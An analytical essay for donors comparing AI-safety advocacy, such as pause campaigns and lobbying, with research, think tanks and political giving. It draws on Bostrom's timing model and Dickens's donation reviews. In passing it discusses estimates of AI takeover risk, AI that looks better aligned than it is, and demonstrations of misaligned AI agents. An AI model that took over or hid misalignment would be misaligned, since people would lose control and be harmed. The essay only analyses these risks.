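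A pause might still do more good than harm, but the details matter. A donor can check whether a group's proposal specifies what evidence would end the pause and who would judge it. An exemption for the military would be a bad sign, because it could move the most dangerous work to places with less public oversight. A plan that stopped the training of large models but ignored improvements in chips and algorithms would also be a bad sign. Developers could combine these improvements as soon as the pause ended, and AI might then advance faster than anyone could handle.

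### What would delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, a campaign that delayed it might cost many lives. Bostrom estimates the trade-off for people who are alive now. He assumes that they will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, their annual risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises their life expectancy when:

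(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%.

The calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most campaigns would at best delay it. Bostrom therefore also models the best time to launch, assuming that research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying of other causes. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under his basic formula is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%.

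The formula probably overstates the harm of short delays. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year for people of every age, which gives them 40 more years on average. The actual rate is less than 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year, because most people are not yet old. Using 0.8% would lengthen the eight-month delay to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the difference is large enough to change the advice.

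#### Does the size of the future settle the matter?

Bostrom himself gave the standard reply in 2003. The future could contain far more people than are alive today, and extinction would prevent all those lives, while a delay would only postpone them. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts every life equally, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

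His recent paper does not withdraw this argument. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he says he had planned to cover future generations too but left them out because the paper was already long. He had also noticed the conflict years earlier. *Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group on his 2014 book, lists his point that the interests of people now alive favour speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the new paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

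The disagreement is largely about whose lives count. A donor who gives a lot of weight to future generations should accept a delay of several years for even a small reduction in risk. A donor who cares only about people alive today should want to know how long a delay a group is seeking and how it expects researchers to use the time.

#### Might misaligned AIs have good lives?

A commenter on Dickens's 2024 review objected that the future could still be good after human extinction, because misaligned AIs might be conscious and happy and build a flourishing civilisation. In that case, a utilitarian who did not care whether minds were biological or digital would expect a good long-term future whether or not humanity survived. They would then only have to weigh the possible deaths of billions of people because of AI against the certain deaths of billions from old age while they waited for it.

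Dickens thought this was the best argument for speed he had considered, but it did not persuade him. Animals evolved to feel happiness because it was useful to them, and he saw no reason why AIs, which did not evolve, would feel it too. The commenter answered that developers train some AIs with rewards, which is somewhat like how animals learn, and that AIs might come to care about their own experiences, among other things.

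Nobody knows who is right about AI consciousness, but the objection requires more than a reasonable chance that AIs would be happy. Suppose a future run by misaligned AIs would on average be 90% as good as one run by people. Human extinction would still destroy a tenth of the future's value, and by Bostrom's reckoning, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about a million years. The argument for speed works only if the AIs' future would be almost as good as humanity's, or better, which is a lot to assume about minds that nobody has built yet.

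### Working with AI companies or against them

An advocacy group can also do harm by gaining influence with an AI company and never using it, or by antagonising a company that might have listened. In 2024 Dickens was 80% confident that additional effort should go into opposing the companies, though he admitted his evidence was weak. He accepted that companies are more powerful than their critics and would probably win a political fight. But he thought effective rules would reduce their profits, so any rules they liked would be too weak, and advocates who gave in to the companies would certainly lose.

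He also thought that people who tried to improve OpenAI from within had generally made matters worse. In one of his examples, the company gained $30 million but, in his view, became no safer. He cited James C. Thomson's 1968 article on the Vietnam War, which described officials who kept quiet about their doubts to preserve their influence and never found the right moment to use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he had seen the same thing happen at OpenAI.

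Safety researchers at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. This may count as a success for insiders, but Dickens was unsure that it reduces existential risk, and a commenter argued that it mainly helped OpenAI release popular, profitable products. Like much safety work, it may have improved AI's behaviour while also speeding its spread.

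Another commenter thought Dickens had chosen examples that failed. Abraham Lincoln helped to end slavery by gaining power in a government that enforced it, and Jimmy Carter became governor of Georgia with the support of racist voters before turning against segregation. These are good examples of change from within, but both men won offices with the power to make decisions. A safety researcher at an AI company usually can't stop a product from being released, so these examples are better evidence about putting people in charge than about employing them as staff.

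McLean's interviewees were divided too. Three thought the field was too close to the companies, where researchers may want their employer to win the race and may have signed contracts restricting what they can say, in some cases for life. Filan was also worried but thought the field needed a balance. He noted that it had mostly worked from the inside, while environmentalists had mostly pressured oil companies from the outside. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued that clever private plans, such as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, usually go wrong, and that it is safer to inform the public and let society decide.

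Since neither approach has a clearly better record, a donor should look at what a group has done with its access. A group that works with a company should be able to name a decision it changed, or a time it criticised the company in public. The donor can ask whether its staff own shares in the company, whether it can publish without permission, and what would make it end the relationship. A group that opposes companies should be able to say which concessions it would accept, and whether it would praise a company that made them.

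## Is advocacy a better use of money than research, think tanks or elections?

A donor who rejects an advocacy group because of its risks will probably give the money to something else, which has its own risks. In 2024 Dickens compared the main options and concluded that policy work was a better use of money than technical research. Within policy work, he preferred advocacy. He published his estimates and his doubts about them, so other donors can check his reasoning.

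### A gift as a vote

Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, treats research like an election. One person's vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. Similarly, a gift to research matters only if it pushes total spending past the amount needed to solve alignment, which means making sure that AI has the aims its makers intend. If other people will spend S, the unknown cost is C and the gift is g, the gift matters when:

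S < C ≤ S + g

His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that people would spend only about $1 billion. If he were fairly sure of both numbers, a gift to research would be almost worthless. For example, if the cost followed a normal distribution with a mean of $100 billion and a standard deviation of $10 billion, the chance that it was as low as $1 billion would be less than one in a billion trillion.

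But nobody knows the cost that precisely. By default, the model gives a 25% chance that alignment costs less than $1 billion and a 25% chance that it costs more than $1 trillion. It uses a log-normal distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for the number of zeros in the cost. This leaves a reasonable chance that the cost is close to what people will spend, so an extra gift might make the difference.

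With these inputs, policy work came out about 3 times as cost-effective as research, and with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, more than 1,000 times as cost-effective. Research came out more cost-effective if the assumed chance of solving alignment without any government action was close to 50%.

Dickens calls the numbers made up, and he built the model after deciding to fund policy work. If the model had contradicted that decision, he would first have changed the model, and changed his mind only if no reasonable version fitted his beliefs. The figure of 3 is therefore better read as a description of his opinion than as independent evidence for it.

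### How much does the answer depend on the inputs?

The figure of 1,000 comes from one change to the model. Dickens raised the lower end of the middle range for the cost from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the value of research fell almost to zero. A simplified calculation that fixes other people's spending at exactly $1 billion gives a much smaller change.

| Middle half of the estimates for the cost | Median cost | Chance that $1 billion is enough | Chance that another $1 million tips the balance |
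|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | About $32 billion | 25% | 1 in 16,000 |
| $10 billion to $1 trillion | $100 billion | 9% | 1 in 21,000 |

In this version the value of research falls by only about a quarter. If policy work were equally valuable in both cases, its advantage over research would rise from 3 times to about 4 times. The far larger fall in Dickens's version must come from another part of his model, perhaps the way it handles uncertain spending, so donors should not rely on the figure of 1,000. The second row also uses the median cost given in his text, while the first row, his default, is somewhat more favourable to research.

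The comparison also depends on total spending on alignment. If new donors raised it to $10 billion, another $1 million would have only about a 1 in 130,000 chance of being decisive under the default costs. Research would then be a worse use of the next gift than policy groups, unless the same donors had also given those groups all the money they could use.

Dickens's later work on letters to legislators offers a rough check on the figure of 3. If policy work is three times as good as research in the first row, $1 million of it has about a 1 in 5,400 chance of preventing a catastrophe. He estimates that changing one result in Congress costs $58 million, so $1 million would have about a 1.7% chance of changing one. For both estimates to be right, a typical changed result would have to lower existential risk by about one percentage point. That is a lot to expect from a single vote in Congress,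 though perhaps not from a vote on a treaty.

#### Where is the harm?

As Dickens describes it, the model has no term for harm on either side. He warns in the same review that bad policy work can backfire, but he treats this as a reason to choose groups carefully and subtracts nothing for it.

Accounting for harm could change the answer. Suppose a dollar does 3 units of good if it goes to policy work and 1 unit if it goes to research, before subtracting harm. If policy work also does 1.5 units of harm on average and research does 0.3, policy work is still better, with a net benefit of 1.5 units against 0.7. If policy work does 2.5 units of harm, research is better, by 0.7 to 0.5. A donor who accepts the figure of 3 can therefore expect substantial harm from policy work and still prefer it, unless the harm cancels most of the benefit.

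### From policy work to protest

The model compares research with policy work as a whole, so it is no reason to choose a protest group over a think tank. Dickens sensed that advocacy was more important than policy research but admitted he had little argument for this. He pointed out that think tanks are most useful if governments have time to work out careful rules, and he didn't think they had. If waiting for better rules raised P(doom) by even one percentage point, he would rather have crude rules now, because he thought rules that stifled the economy would be less than 1% as bad as extinction.

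Dickens was 60% confident that talking to policymakers would do more good than talking to the public if both had similar funding, but he chose protests because they had so little funding. In a comment on Manifund, he called PauseAI "the only game in town for public advocacy" and thought it was too early to say whether it was doing a good job.

These were his top five groups out of the 28 he reviewed.

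| Rank in 2024 | Group | Main reason | Planned gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Safety and Governance Fund | Cheap tests that could improve many other campaigns | $5,000 |
| 2 | PauseAI US | Very little money goes to protests, and institutions avoid them | $30,000 |
| 3 | Center for AI Policy | Lobbies in the United States about existential risk and needs money | None |
| 4 | Palisade Research | Similar, with demonstrations for policymakers | None |
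| 5 | MIRI | Trust in its leaders' priorities | None |

PauseAI US received the most because Dickens did not want to supply too much of the first group's small budget. He had also given PauseAI Global $5,000 before he wrote the review, when he thought it and PauseAI US were still one organisation. In 2025 he planned to give PauseAI US another $40,000.

In his 2025 review, Dickens put P(doom) at around 50% and said no plan looked feasible to him, including a pause. He called campaigning for a pause the least bad plan, but he had no strong argument for this view; it just seemed true to him. He also said he was unqualified to judge AI policy groups but trusted nobody else enough to do it for him.

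#### Donors who would reverse the ranking

Other informed people rank the same groups in almost the opposite order to Dickens. Samin thought donations to PauseAI US did more harm than good. Another commenter on the 2024 review, who mostly relied on the judgement of others, said Dickens's ranking was negatively correlated with their own. Founders Pledge recommended seven AI policy groups at the time, and Dickens noted that these included his three least favourites. He thought Founders Pledge's researchers cared too much about status and about building influence to use later.

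Much of this disagreement is about strategy. Someone who thinks quiet relationships with officials will eventually produce results will rank established think tanks highly and worry that protesters will embarrass them. Someone who thinks time is short, and that people who build influence seldom use it, will rank the protesters higher. More information about PauseAI US's meetings or press releases would not resolve the disagreement, so a donor can't simply follow the reviewer who has studied the groups longest.

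Donors who disagree about strategy sometimes favour the same group. Dickens distrusted Open Philanthropy's judgement on AI policy, but a grant investigator wrote that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to Palisade. A group that appeals to both sides is probably a safer choice than one that appeals to only one, though it may also need the money less.

### Would campaigns cost safety its friends in the companies?

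One commenter on Dickens's 2024 review suggested that advocacy could harm alignment research by antagonising AI companies. The commenter expected AI systems to do much of the work on alignment during about a year of very fast progress. The outcome might then depend on whether OpenAI's executives decided at a meeting to give 10% or 20% of those systems to alignment. The commenter thought the executives would probably give more if they saw safety as a respectable concern than if they saw it as their enemies' ideology, so five more bills like SB 1047 might not be worth turning the companies against it.

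The commenter still favoured campaigns that achieve a lot for the goodwill they use up, and wanted to prepare for a pause campaign later, when the danger would be more obvious. Dickens said the comment had made him more uncertain, but replied that the argument rests on the assumptions that alignment is fairly easy, progress will not be too sudden and the executives are open to persuasion. He added that he didn't expect protests for a pause to work either.

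Another commenter asked why so many people concerned with safety had left OpenAI if staying was so valuable. Their departures suggest that friendly relations had not given them enough influence, although the companies might have behaved worse without them.

This is a better objection than a general warning about backfire because it specifies who would react and how. But a donor should count only the goodwill that would be lost because of one more gift. After the industry's spending on the 2026 elections, a few more protests by PauseAI US are unlikely to determine how executives see the safety movement. The objection is stronger against a campaign that insults a company's safety researchers, since they would be the ones asking for the extra 10%.

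### Is advocacy still neglected?

By 2026 more people were urging donors to move money from research to advocacy. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that donors should stop giving to AI-safety research and consider 501(c)(4) lobbying groups instead. According to the essay, the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the top-spending AI-safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. Meanwhile FAR.AI, a research organisation, raised more than $30 million, and MATS, which trains researchers, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving.

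The essay compares gifts by their after-tax cost to the donor. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. Giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group would cost the donor the same, so the group would have to achieve about 1.5 times as much per dollar to be the better choice. Since 2026, donors have been unable to deduct gifts totalling up to 0.5% of their income, so someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 loses no deduction by choosing a lobbying group. The figures are different for people who donate shares.

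Dickens replied to the essay that the choice between research and advocacy matters more than the legal form, and its author agreed. PauseAI US, Palisade and other charities also do advocacy and are short of money, so a donor can fund it without giving up the tax deduction. Another commenter listed several policy grants by Coefficient Giving that the essay had missed. The author answered that these had all gone to charities. Most money for policy research does, but that doesn't show that nobody was paying for policy work.

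#### Researchers and advocates

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, makes a similar case based on experience of meeting officials. It cites an estimate of 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI governance, based on 202.5 full-time posts in research and 55.75 in advocacy. The essay recommends one advocate for every researcher, or even three. If the total number of posts stayed the same, about 73 would have to move from research to advocacy to reach the first ratio, and about 138 to reach the second.

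The estimate comes from Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that Dickens ranked third. Funders later declined to support the group, so its staff had a reason to think that advocacy was neglected. CeSIA's head also runs the kind of organisation the essay wants donors to fund, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The ratio is close to the three to one that Dickens cited, so it is probably about right. But it doesn't show that the field has too few advocates, because the field may need more researchers than advocates.

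The better argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* is that governments and companies are not using what researchers already know. Anthropic received SaferAI's highest safety rating, 35%, but a company that combined the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 59%. More research would not make companies adopt those practices, but a law might.

The essay also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45% if companies carried on roughly as they were. With a strong international agreement and a slowdown, he first put it at 7% and later at 19%. Even the later figure implies that an agreement would remove more than half the risk. However, that is the value of an agreement, not of a campaign for one. To match research in the first row of the earlier table,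 $1 million of advocacy would have to raise the chance of such an agreement by about 1 in 4,200.

Some of the evidence that officials are unaware of the danger is weaker than it looked. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter used an AI model to read them all and found that 108, or 7%, raised concerns such as losing control of AI. The essay's author accepted that the search was too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1% discussed extinction or something equally severe.

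Another commenter doubted that existing safety practices would be enough even if every company followed them. The author replied that making companies test their systems and report incidents would also show whether those practices fail. This is persuasive for measures that produce information. The essay's answer to people who fear that advocacy will make AI partisan or lead to bad laws is that both have already happened, which is less persuasive because a campaign can still make these problems worse.

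#### The grassroots groups

Gates, who once founded a grassroots group called Humans in Control, argued in November 2026 that grassroots groups were very short of money. Gates also thinks that groups constantly worried about running out of money may avoid ambitious projects they could carry out well, and wants donors to act within weeks, not months, because the opportunity to slow AI down may be short. The groups wrote their own entries in the survey and nobody independently verified them, so the survey is useful for finding groups that say they need money, but not for judging which would use it well.

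Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, thinks a good outcome would be much more likely if the many people already worried about AI cared more about it, because politicians fear that voters will blame them for a disaster they were warned about. Wiblin also thinks the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if it made the issue its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and they need machines worth tens of billions of dollars.

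#### When does neglect matter?

A common rule of thumb is that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. Dickens uses a version of this rule to compare work on AI risk with work to make AI good for animals. Under the rule, if research receives ten times as much money as advocacy, advocacy is the better choice unless research is more than ten times as promising overall. That would explain why he funds protests even though he expects them to fail.

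The rule helps only if the work does some good. If a group is net-negative, filling its funding gap lets it do more damage. The gap may also be a warning sign if large funders left it because they expected harm, and not just to protect their own reputations.

Some kinds of advocacy are no longer neglected, either. By October 2026, Hashim and Irwin were describing the safety side's PACs as a major funding force. That side's committees spent about 100 times PauseAI US's projected budget on that year's elections. A donor persuaded in 2024 that politics had too little money should now ask which kinds still do. Letter campaigns and local groups still have very little, while another gift to a large super PAC adds to a much bigger total.

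A group with three staff can't spend an extra $5 million well within a year, however neglected its work is. Small donors couldn't give to ControlAI at the time of the essay on lobbying groups, because it accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more.

### How could the alternatives do harm?

#### Research

Safety research can speed up AI development by making AI easier to sell, as reinforcement learning from human feedback may have done. Dickens adds that this method makes AI look better aligned than it is, which could lead people to keep developing it when they should stop.

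Explaining the dangers of AI can itself speed up AI development. When someone on Manifund sought funding to explain how AI might accelerate AI research, Dickens guessed that the project would slightly increase existential risk, because a clearer explanation would make people more eager to try using AI this way. Critics raise the same objection to campaigns that stress how powerful AI will be, and donors should consider it for both kinds of project.

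This harm is harder to see than the harm from a protest that goes wrong, because a safety method that helps a company sell more powerful AI is still published as a success. A donor to research can ask who will use the results and whether the results would help a developer build a more capable system. Work on detecting deception in AI systems is probably safer in this respect than work on making them better at following instructions, though companies can profit from both.

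Research and advocacy also depend on each other. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues for moving money towards advocacy, but it also reports that its author uses one experiment on misaligned AI agents in every presentation to policymakers. It recommends funding more such demonstrations, along with research into which arguments persuade officials. It also predicts that AI will take over much of the research but not the slow work of getting people to agree, which would make advocates relatively more valuable over time. But if AI systems can do alignment research, research funding can buy computing power as well as staff, so research might be able to use far more money than it can now.

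#### Think tanks and fellowships

A fellowship funds people but usually cannot control what they do once in office. Dickens objected that some of Horizon's fellows argued against worrying about existential risk at all. He was only 55% confident that the world would be better off without Horizon, but he thought its expected impact would be low even if it did no harm.

One commenter thought this criticism of Horizon was too harsh, because people who know very little about AI are already making important decisions in Washington, and a fellow who understands the technology could improve on that. This argument is good if the aim is to make government more competent, but weaker if a donor's only aim is to prevent extinction.

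Think tanks can also give governments ideas that increase the danger. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, had received $105 million from Open Philanthropy by the 2024 review. Dickens thought one of its reports, on how the US military could use AI to increase its power, was harmful on balance. Someone who thinks an American lead in AI makes the world safer would disagree. The centre had received over 230 times PauseAI US's projected 2026 budget, so even a small amount of harm per dollar could add up to more harm than a protest group could do.

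#### Elections

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, estimates that gifts to politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. The essay on lobbying groups repeats his estimate but says the essay's author had not verified it. Legal caps on political gifts may make small donors especially valuable. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Dickens that the group depends on small donors to fund its PAC, even if the organisation has plenty of money.

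A gift to a candidate also supports everything else the candidate does. When Scott Wiener and Alex Bores were running for Congress, Dickens worried that they might polarise the issue, make AI safety look bad or never propose anything strong enough to prevent extinction. The donor can also be a liability. According to the essay, Sam Bankman-Fried's support probably hurt Carrick Flynn's chances when Flynn ran for Congress in 2022.

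*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) recommends that AI safety campaigners adopt the message and tactics of the populist left. The writer, who managed Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, sees AI safety as a fight against corporate power and argues that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be an ally once a law threatens its profits. That message may excite left-wing voters, but it could put off Republicans who might support limits on AI.

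The fear of polarisation may be exaggerated. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that when a politician adopts a popular policy, the politician looks better and the policy looks no worse. It cites Bernie Sanders's opposition to Flock surveillance cameras, which many right-wing social media users praised while insulting him, and Donald Trump's retreat on tariffs under intense partisan criticism. The post also favours funding right-wing groups worried about AI.

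The examples show that partisan support does not always ruin a popular cause, but garrison chose them to make that point. Other pressures may explain the retreat on tariffs, and praising a rival's opinion online is much easier than voting for the rival's bill. Limits on advanced AI would need to survive changes of government, so a donor who funds a group on the left should consider funding one on the right as well. Two groups that attack each other in public might still agree about AI, and each can reach officials who would never meet the other group.

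### What if extinction is very unlikely?

All these comparisons assume that AI poses a serious existential risk. One commenter on Dickens's 2024 review put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years below one in a million, and asked Dickens how low the chance would have to be for him to donate to animal welfare instead. Dickens roughly guessed a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 30% chance that it would then quickly kill everyone, for a combined chance of 6%.

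The commenter tried to show that a 6% chance of everyone dying was impossibly high. In data on wars, a war ten times as deadly is about 40 times as rare. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, a 6% chance that everyone dies would imply a 239% chance that at least a tenth of people die. Dickens replied that AI does not fit the pattern, because he expects a superintelligence to kill either everyone or nobody. He added that a donor who is 99% sure of the commenter's model should still worry about the other 1%. If the risk is 6% there, the overall risk is at least 0.06%, or 600 times the commenter's limit.

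Dickens is right that wars are a poor guide to a technology that might take control from everyone at once. But his 6% was an off-the-cuff guess, and the choice of cause depends heavily on it. If we count only people alive today, halving a one-in-a-million risk would save about 4,000 lives on average, and no donor could hope to halve it. Reducing a 6% risk by one ten-thousandth of its size would save about 48,000. Someone who agrees with the commenter should probably give to another cause, even if advocacy is a much better way to reduce AI risk than research.

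Dickens was 90% confident that the welfare of today's animals matters far more in total than that of today's people, and for years he gave to groups that focused on animals. He was only 65% confident that, at current funding levels, work on existential risk did more good than work on the long-term future of animals. By 2025 he was more worried that an AI with the aims people intended could still be bad for animals. He reasoned that if there is a 20% chance of that, the problem deserves much more money, because it receives far less than 20% as much as AI safety. He still preferred groups campaigning for a pause, partly because a pause would give people more time to work on both problems. A donor who thinks a pause is unachievable does not have that reason, and might do better to fund work on AI and animals directly.

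## How can a donor check a group, and what can they do besides give or refuse?

Donors can read an advocacy group's press releases, reports and budget, but they seldom learn what its staff tell officials in private, so they can miss good work as well as mistakes. Dickens's 2024 review started a long argument about how well an outsider can judge such groups and about whether a reviewer should let them see criticism before publishing it.

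Dickens spent an hour or two on each of the 28 groups, and stopped once he found a reason not to fund it. He did not show the groups his drafts. One commenter, who did not mention an employer, objected that many policy groups work on things they can't discuss publicly. Such a group may explain its work in confidence to someone who asks, but say nothing if a reviewer attacks it in public. The commenter thought a reviewer with so many readers had some duty to let groups check the facts before publication, and suggested consulting someone who had worked for the US government.

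Another commenter defended him. Small donors can judge only what they can see, so a group that keeps its work private has to accept getting no credit from them for it. Large funders see more, and can give extra to groups whose secrecy makes it harder to raise money elsewhere. This division of labour is reasonable if the large funders judge well, which Dickens doubted.

### What would the groups have corrected?

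Dickens's mistake about MIRI's work with policymakers illustrates the argument. Someone from MIRI told him that it had a new team working on technical questions of governance, mostly for policymakers and people in related work. The same person had also just spent a week in Washington, mostly meeting policymakers, on a third trip that year. Little of this work was visible from outside. Dickens added a correction the next day and thought somewhat better of MIRI, but still ranked it fifth.

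Larks, who used to publish reviews of AI-safety groups, thought the case showed that groups don't choose carefully what to disclose. Small ones often leave out basic facts that they would happily explain in an email. Larks used a template and a spreadsheet to send each group the section about it, allowed a few days for comments and then decided which comments to accept. Someone else remembered Larks dropping sections when groups objected, but Larks could recall doing so only once.

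Dickens considered talking to the groups before publishing but decided against it. He thought it would take so long that he might have to make his 2024 gifts before he could publish, and he worried that it would make him too polite to say harsh things that were true. The groups could still reply in the comments, as MIRI did, though people who had already read the first version might never see the correction.

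He could have avoided most of the work by sending drafts only to his finalists and the groups he criticised most severely. If each exchange took 20 minutes, checking all 28 groups would have added about nine hours to a project of 28 to 56 hours, while checking ten would have added just over three. At the same rate, a donor with a shortlist of two would need about 40 minutes.

Critics can let a group review a draft without softening their criticism. *Nuclear power advocacy an EA climate philanthropy mistake* criticises Giving Green, a nonprofit that recommends climate charities, which saw a draft in advance. Giving Green and the writer exchanged detailed feedback and spoke directly. Giving Green thanked the writer and explained where it still disagreed, so readers could see both arguments together.

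### Can a donor give credit for secret work?

A group can claim secret successes whether or not it has any, so Dickens treated public reports as a sample of a group's work. He thought that if the reports were poor, the group's private advice was probably poor too. One commenter replied that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience does most of its good through private policy work, so its unimpressive publications might not matter much. This is plausible, but a donor can't fund every group for which someone makes the same claim.

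Dickens relied on confidential information himself. One reason he gave for ranking Samin's AI Safety and Governance Fund first was that Samin had reasonable plans for using the results of the fund's message tests. Samin had shared the plans with him privately and asked him not to publish them, so readers of the review had to trust Dickens's opinion of them.

A donor offered private information can ask to check it with someone else. A lobbying group might name a legislative aide who would confirm that its briefing led to a particular question or amendment, or let a larger funder who has seen its private work describe it in general terms. A group that can offer neither may still be good, but the donor should judge it mainly on its public record. The donor should also ask these contacts about harm. The aide, for example, could say whether the group's staff exaggerated or whether the office would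 meet them again.

In 2025 Dickens favoured transparent groups more than he had before. Of the lobbying groups whose donors get no tax deduction, he tentatively preferred ControlAI, partly because it was the most transparent. He found Americans for Responsible Innovation "pretty opaque" and had not decided how much that should worry him. But in 2024 he had noticed a problem he couldn't solve, which was that he wouldn't fund a group if he couldn't work out what it did, yet writing about its work left its staff less time to do it.

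### Whom should a donor trust?

Unlike Dickens, most donors will rely on someone else's research, if only because few have 50 hours to spare.

#### Open Philanthropy

Dickens counted a grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, against a policy group because he was 80% confident that the funder had bad judgement on AI policy. He thought it preferred groups that seem respectable and play down the risk of extinction, and that it would not fund work against AI companies.

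Neel Nanda, an AI-safety researcher, objected that even if a funder is often wrong, the opposite of what it believes is not reliably true. He also doubted that all AI policy groups fall into two camps that undo each other's work. He would have been more sympathetic to the argument that Open Philanthropy's money makes a group less neglected. After Dickens explained that he gave a grant only limited weight, Nanda called the position reasonable given its premises, though he still rejected some of them.

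Their disagreement depends on which groups they expect the funder to choose. Suppose a quarter of policy groups are excellent. If the funder supports 20% of the excellent groups and 40% of the others, a group with a grant has about a 14% chance of being excellent. If those rates are reversed, the chance is 40%. In both cases, the grant is too weak as evidence to replace an afternoon of reading the group's own work.

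In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy staff member complained of a growing number of misconceptions about what its global catastrophic risks team funds and why. The same page describes public argument as a small part of the work, perhaps necessary but far from sufficient, compared with years of effort behind the scenes. If this is right, a donor who judges groups by their publications will miss much of the best work. But donors who give groups credit for that work have to trust the few people who can see it.

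#### Founders Pledge and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Of the groups Founders Pledge recommended, Dickens liked Horizon, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology least. He attributed these recommendations to the researchers' concern with status, but the researchers may also have seen private work that he had not. A donor could ask them which reason explains their choices. An adviser who can say roughly what changed their mind deserves more trust than one who only says that insiders think highly of the group.

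Dickens trusted the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than any other grantmaker. The fund makes no recommendations for individual donors, but it publishes a list of groups that it thinks could use more money. In 2025 it also matched gifts, up to $1.3 million for MIRI and $900,000 for Palisade.

The fund's comments on Samin's project show why a donor should ask what an adviser means by harm. The recommender who feared that the project would overwhelm effective altruism with newcomers also wrote that it "may be worthy of some support", but that other groups had to come first. One commenter thought the fear about newcomers was completely misplaced, because campaigners need huge numbers of ordinary people to pressure politicians. A large influx of newcomers might well harm the effective altruism movement and still make a catastrophe less likely, so a donor who cares mainly about the catastrophe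 should give the recommender's worry less weight.

Samin published this criticism himself. He had earlier told donors that they should think less of his work because the fund's main process had not given him money, although this also made their gifts more valuable. Groups seldom volunteer evidence against themselves, and donors can reasonably count it in their favour when they do.

#### How experienced are the grantmakers?

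The former head of the Center for AI Policy searched the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI-safety grantmaking staff at five large funders. He found nobody who had been a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement. One person had spent a decade raising money for conventional charities, three had held other jobs at such charities for a few years, and two had held such jobs briefly. Major funders had declined to support his group, so he had a reason to find fault with them, but he sent the five funders his article a week before publishing it and says that none of their corrections affected his main point.

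He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which independent judges scored applications against published criteria. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He thinks AI-safety funders should also write down their criteria and explain any decision that departs from them.

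His count doesn't show that the funders choose badly. Nobody can count avoided catastrophes the way they can count flats, so experience with one kind of grant may not help much with the other. Published scores could also encourage a group to chase points, for example by holding more meetings with officials who already agree with it. But a donor loses very little by writing down three or four criteria before reading a group's appeal. Having them in writing makes it harder to excuse a misleading flyer from a group the donor likes, or to invent a new objection to one the donor dislikes.

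#### Why public reviews lean towards praise

Reviewers often keep warnings about bad groups private, so donors may be wrong to assume that someone would have warned them. Mowshowitz left groups out of *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* without comment if he thought they were poor choices or expected his full opinion to hurt them. He also offered to remove any group that asked. Other groups are missing only because he lacked time, so a donor can't tell why a particular group is missing.

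Giving Green's *Our Mistakes* (2022) explains how the organisation came to a similar policy. Until 2022, Giving Green published short reviews of groups it had considered but not recommended. Some of the groups disputed the reasons or thought the reviews would put donors off, and few people read them. Giving Green has since removed all the reviews, though it may answer questions about a particular group in private. A donor who wants to know the case against an advocacy group will usually have to write to a reviewer and ask.

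### Does the donor or adviser have something to lose?

People who own shares in AI companies have a financial reason to dislike campaigns to stop those companies. Dickens noted that some of Open Philanthropy's employees would make money if AI companies did well. He was also reluctant to trust Manifund's regranters, who each get a budget to give away as they choose, because three of the six had worked for AI companies or still did.

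For most people, a single gift would barely affect the expected value of their own AI shares. Suppose a pause would destroy 80% of the value of AI shares, and a $10,000 gift makes a pause one in a million more likely. A donor with $1 million in these shares would lose an average of 80 cents on them by making the gift. A donor with $10 billion would lose $8,000, so the gift would cost them $18,000 in total.

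The smaller investor may still be biased, because it is unpleasant to believe in a policy that would wipe out most of one's savings. Replying to comments on his review, Dickens said that buying shares on the stock market probably helps a company only slightly, while investing in a private company is much worse. He agreed that conflicts of interest were a serious concern and might partly explain why big funders don't support a pause. One suggestion in the discussion was to own so few AI shares that one wouldn't mind if regulation reduced their value.

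Many employees of AI companies can't follow that advice yet because they aren't allowed to sell their shares. They could ask someone who holds no such shares to rank the same groups, and compare rankings only after both have finished. If the employee ranked every group that opposes the companies lower than the other person did, the employee has reason to look at those groups again.

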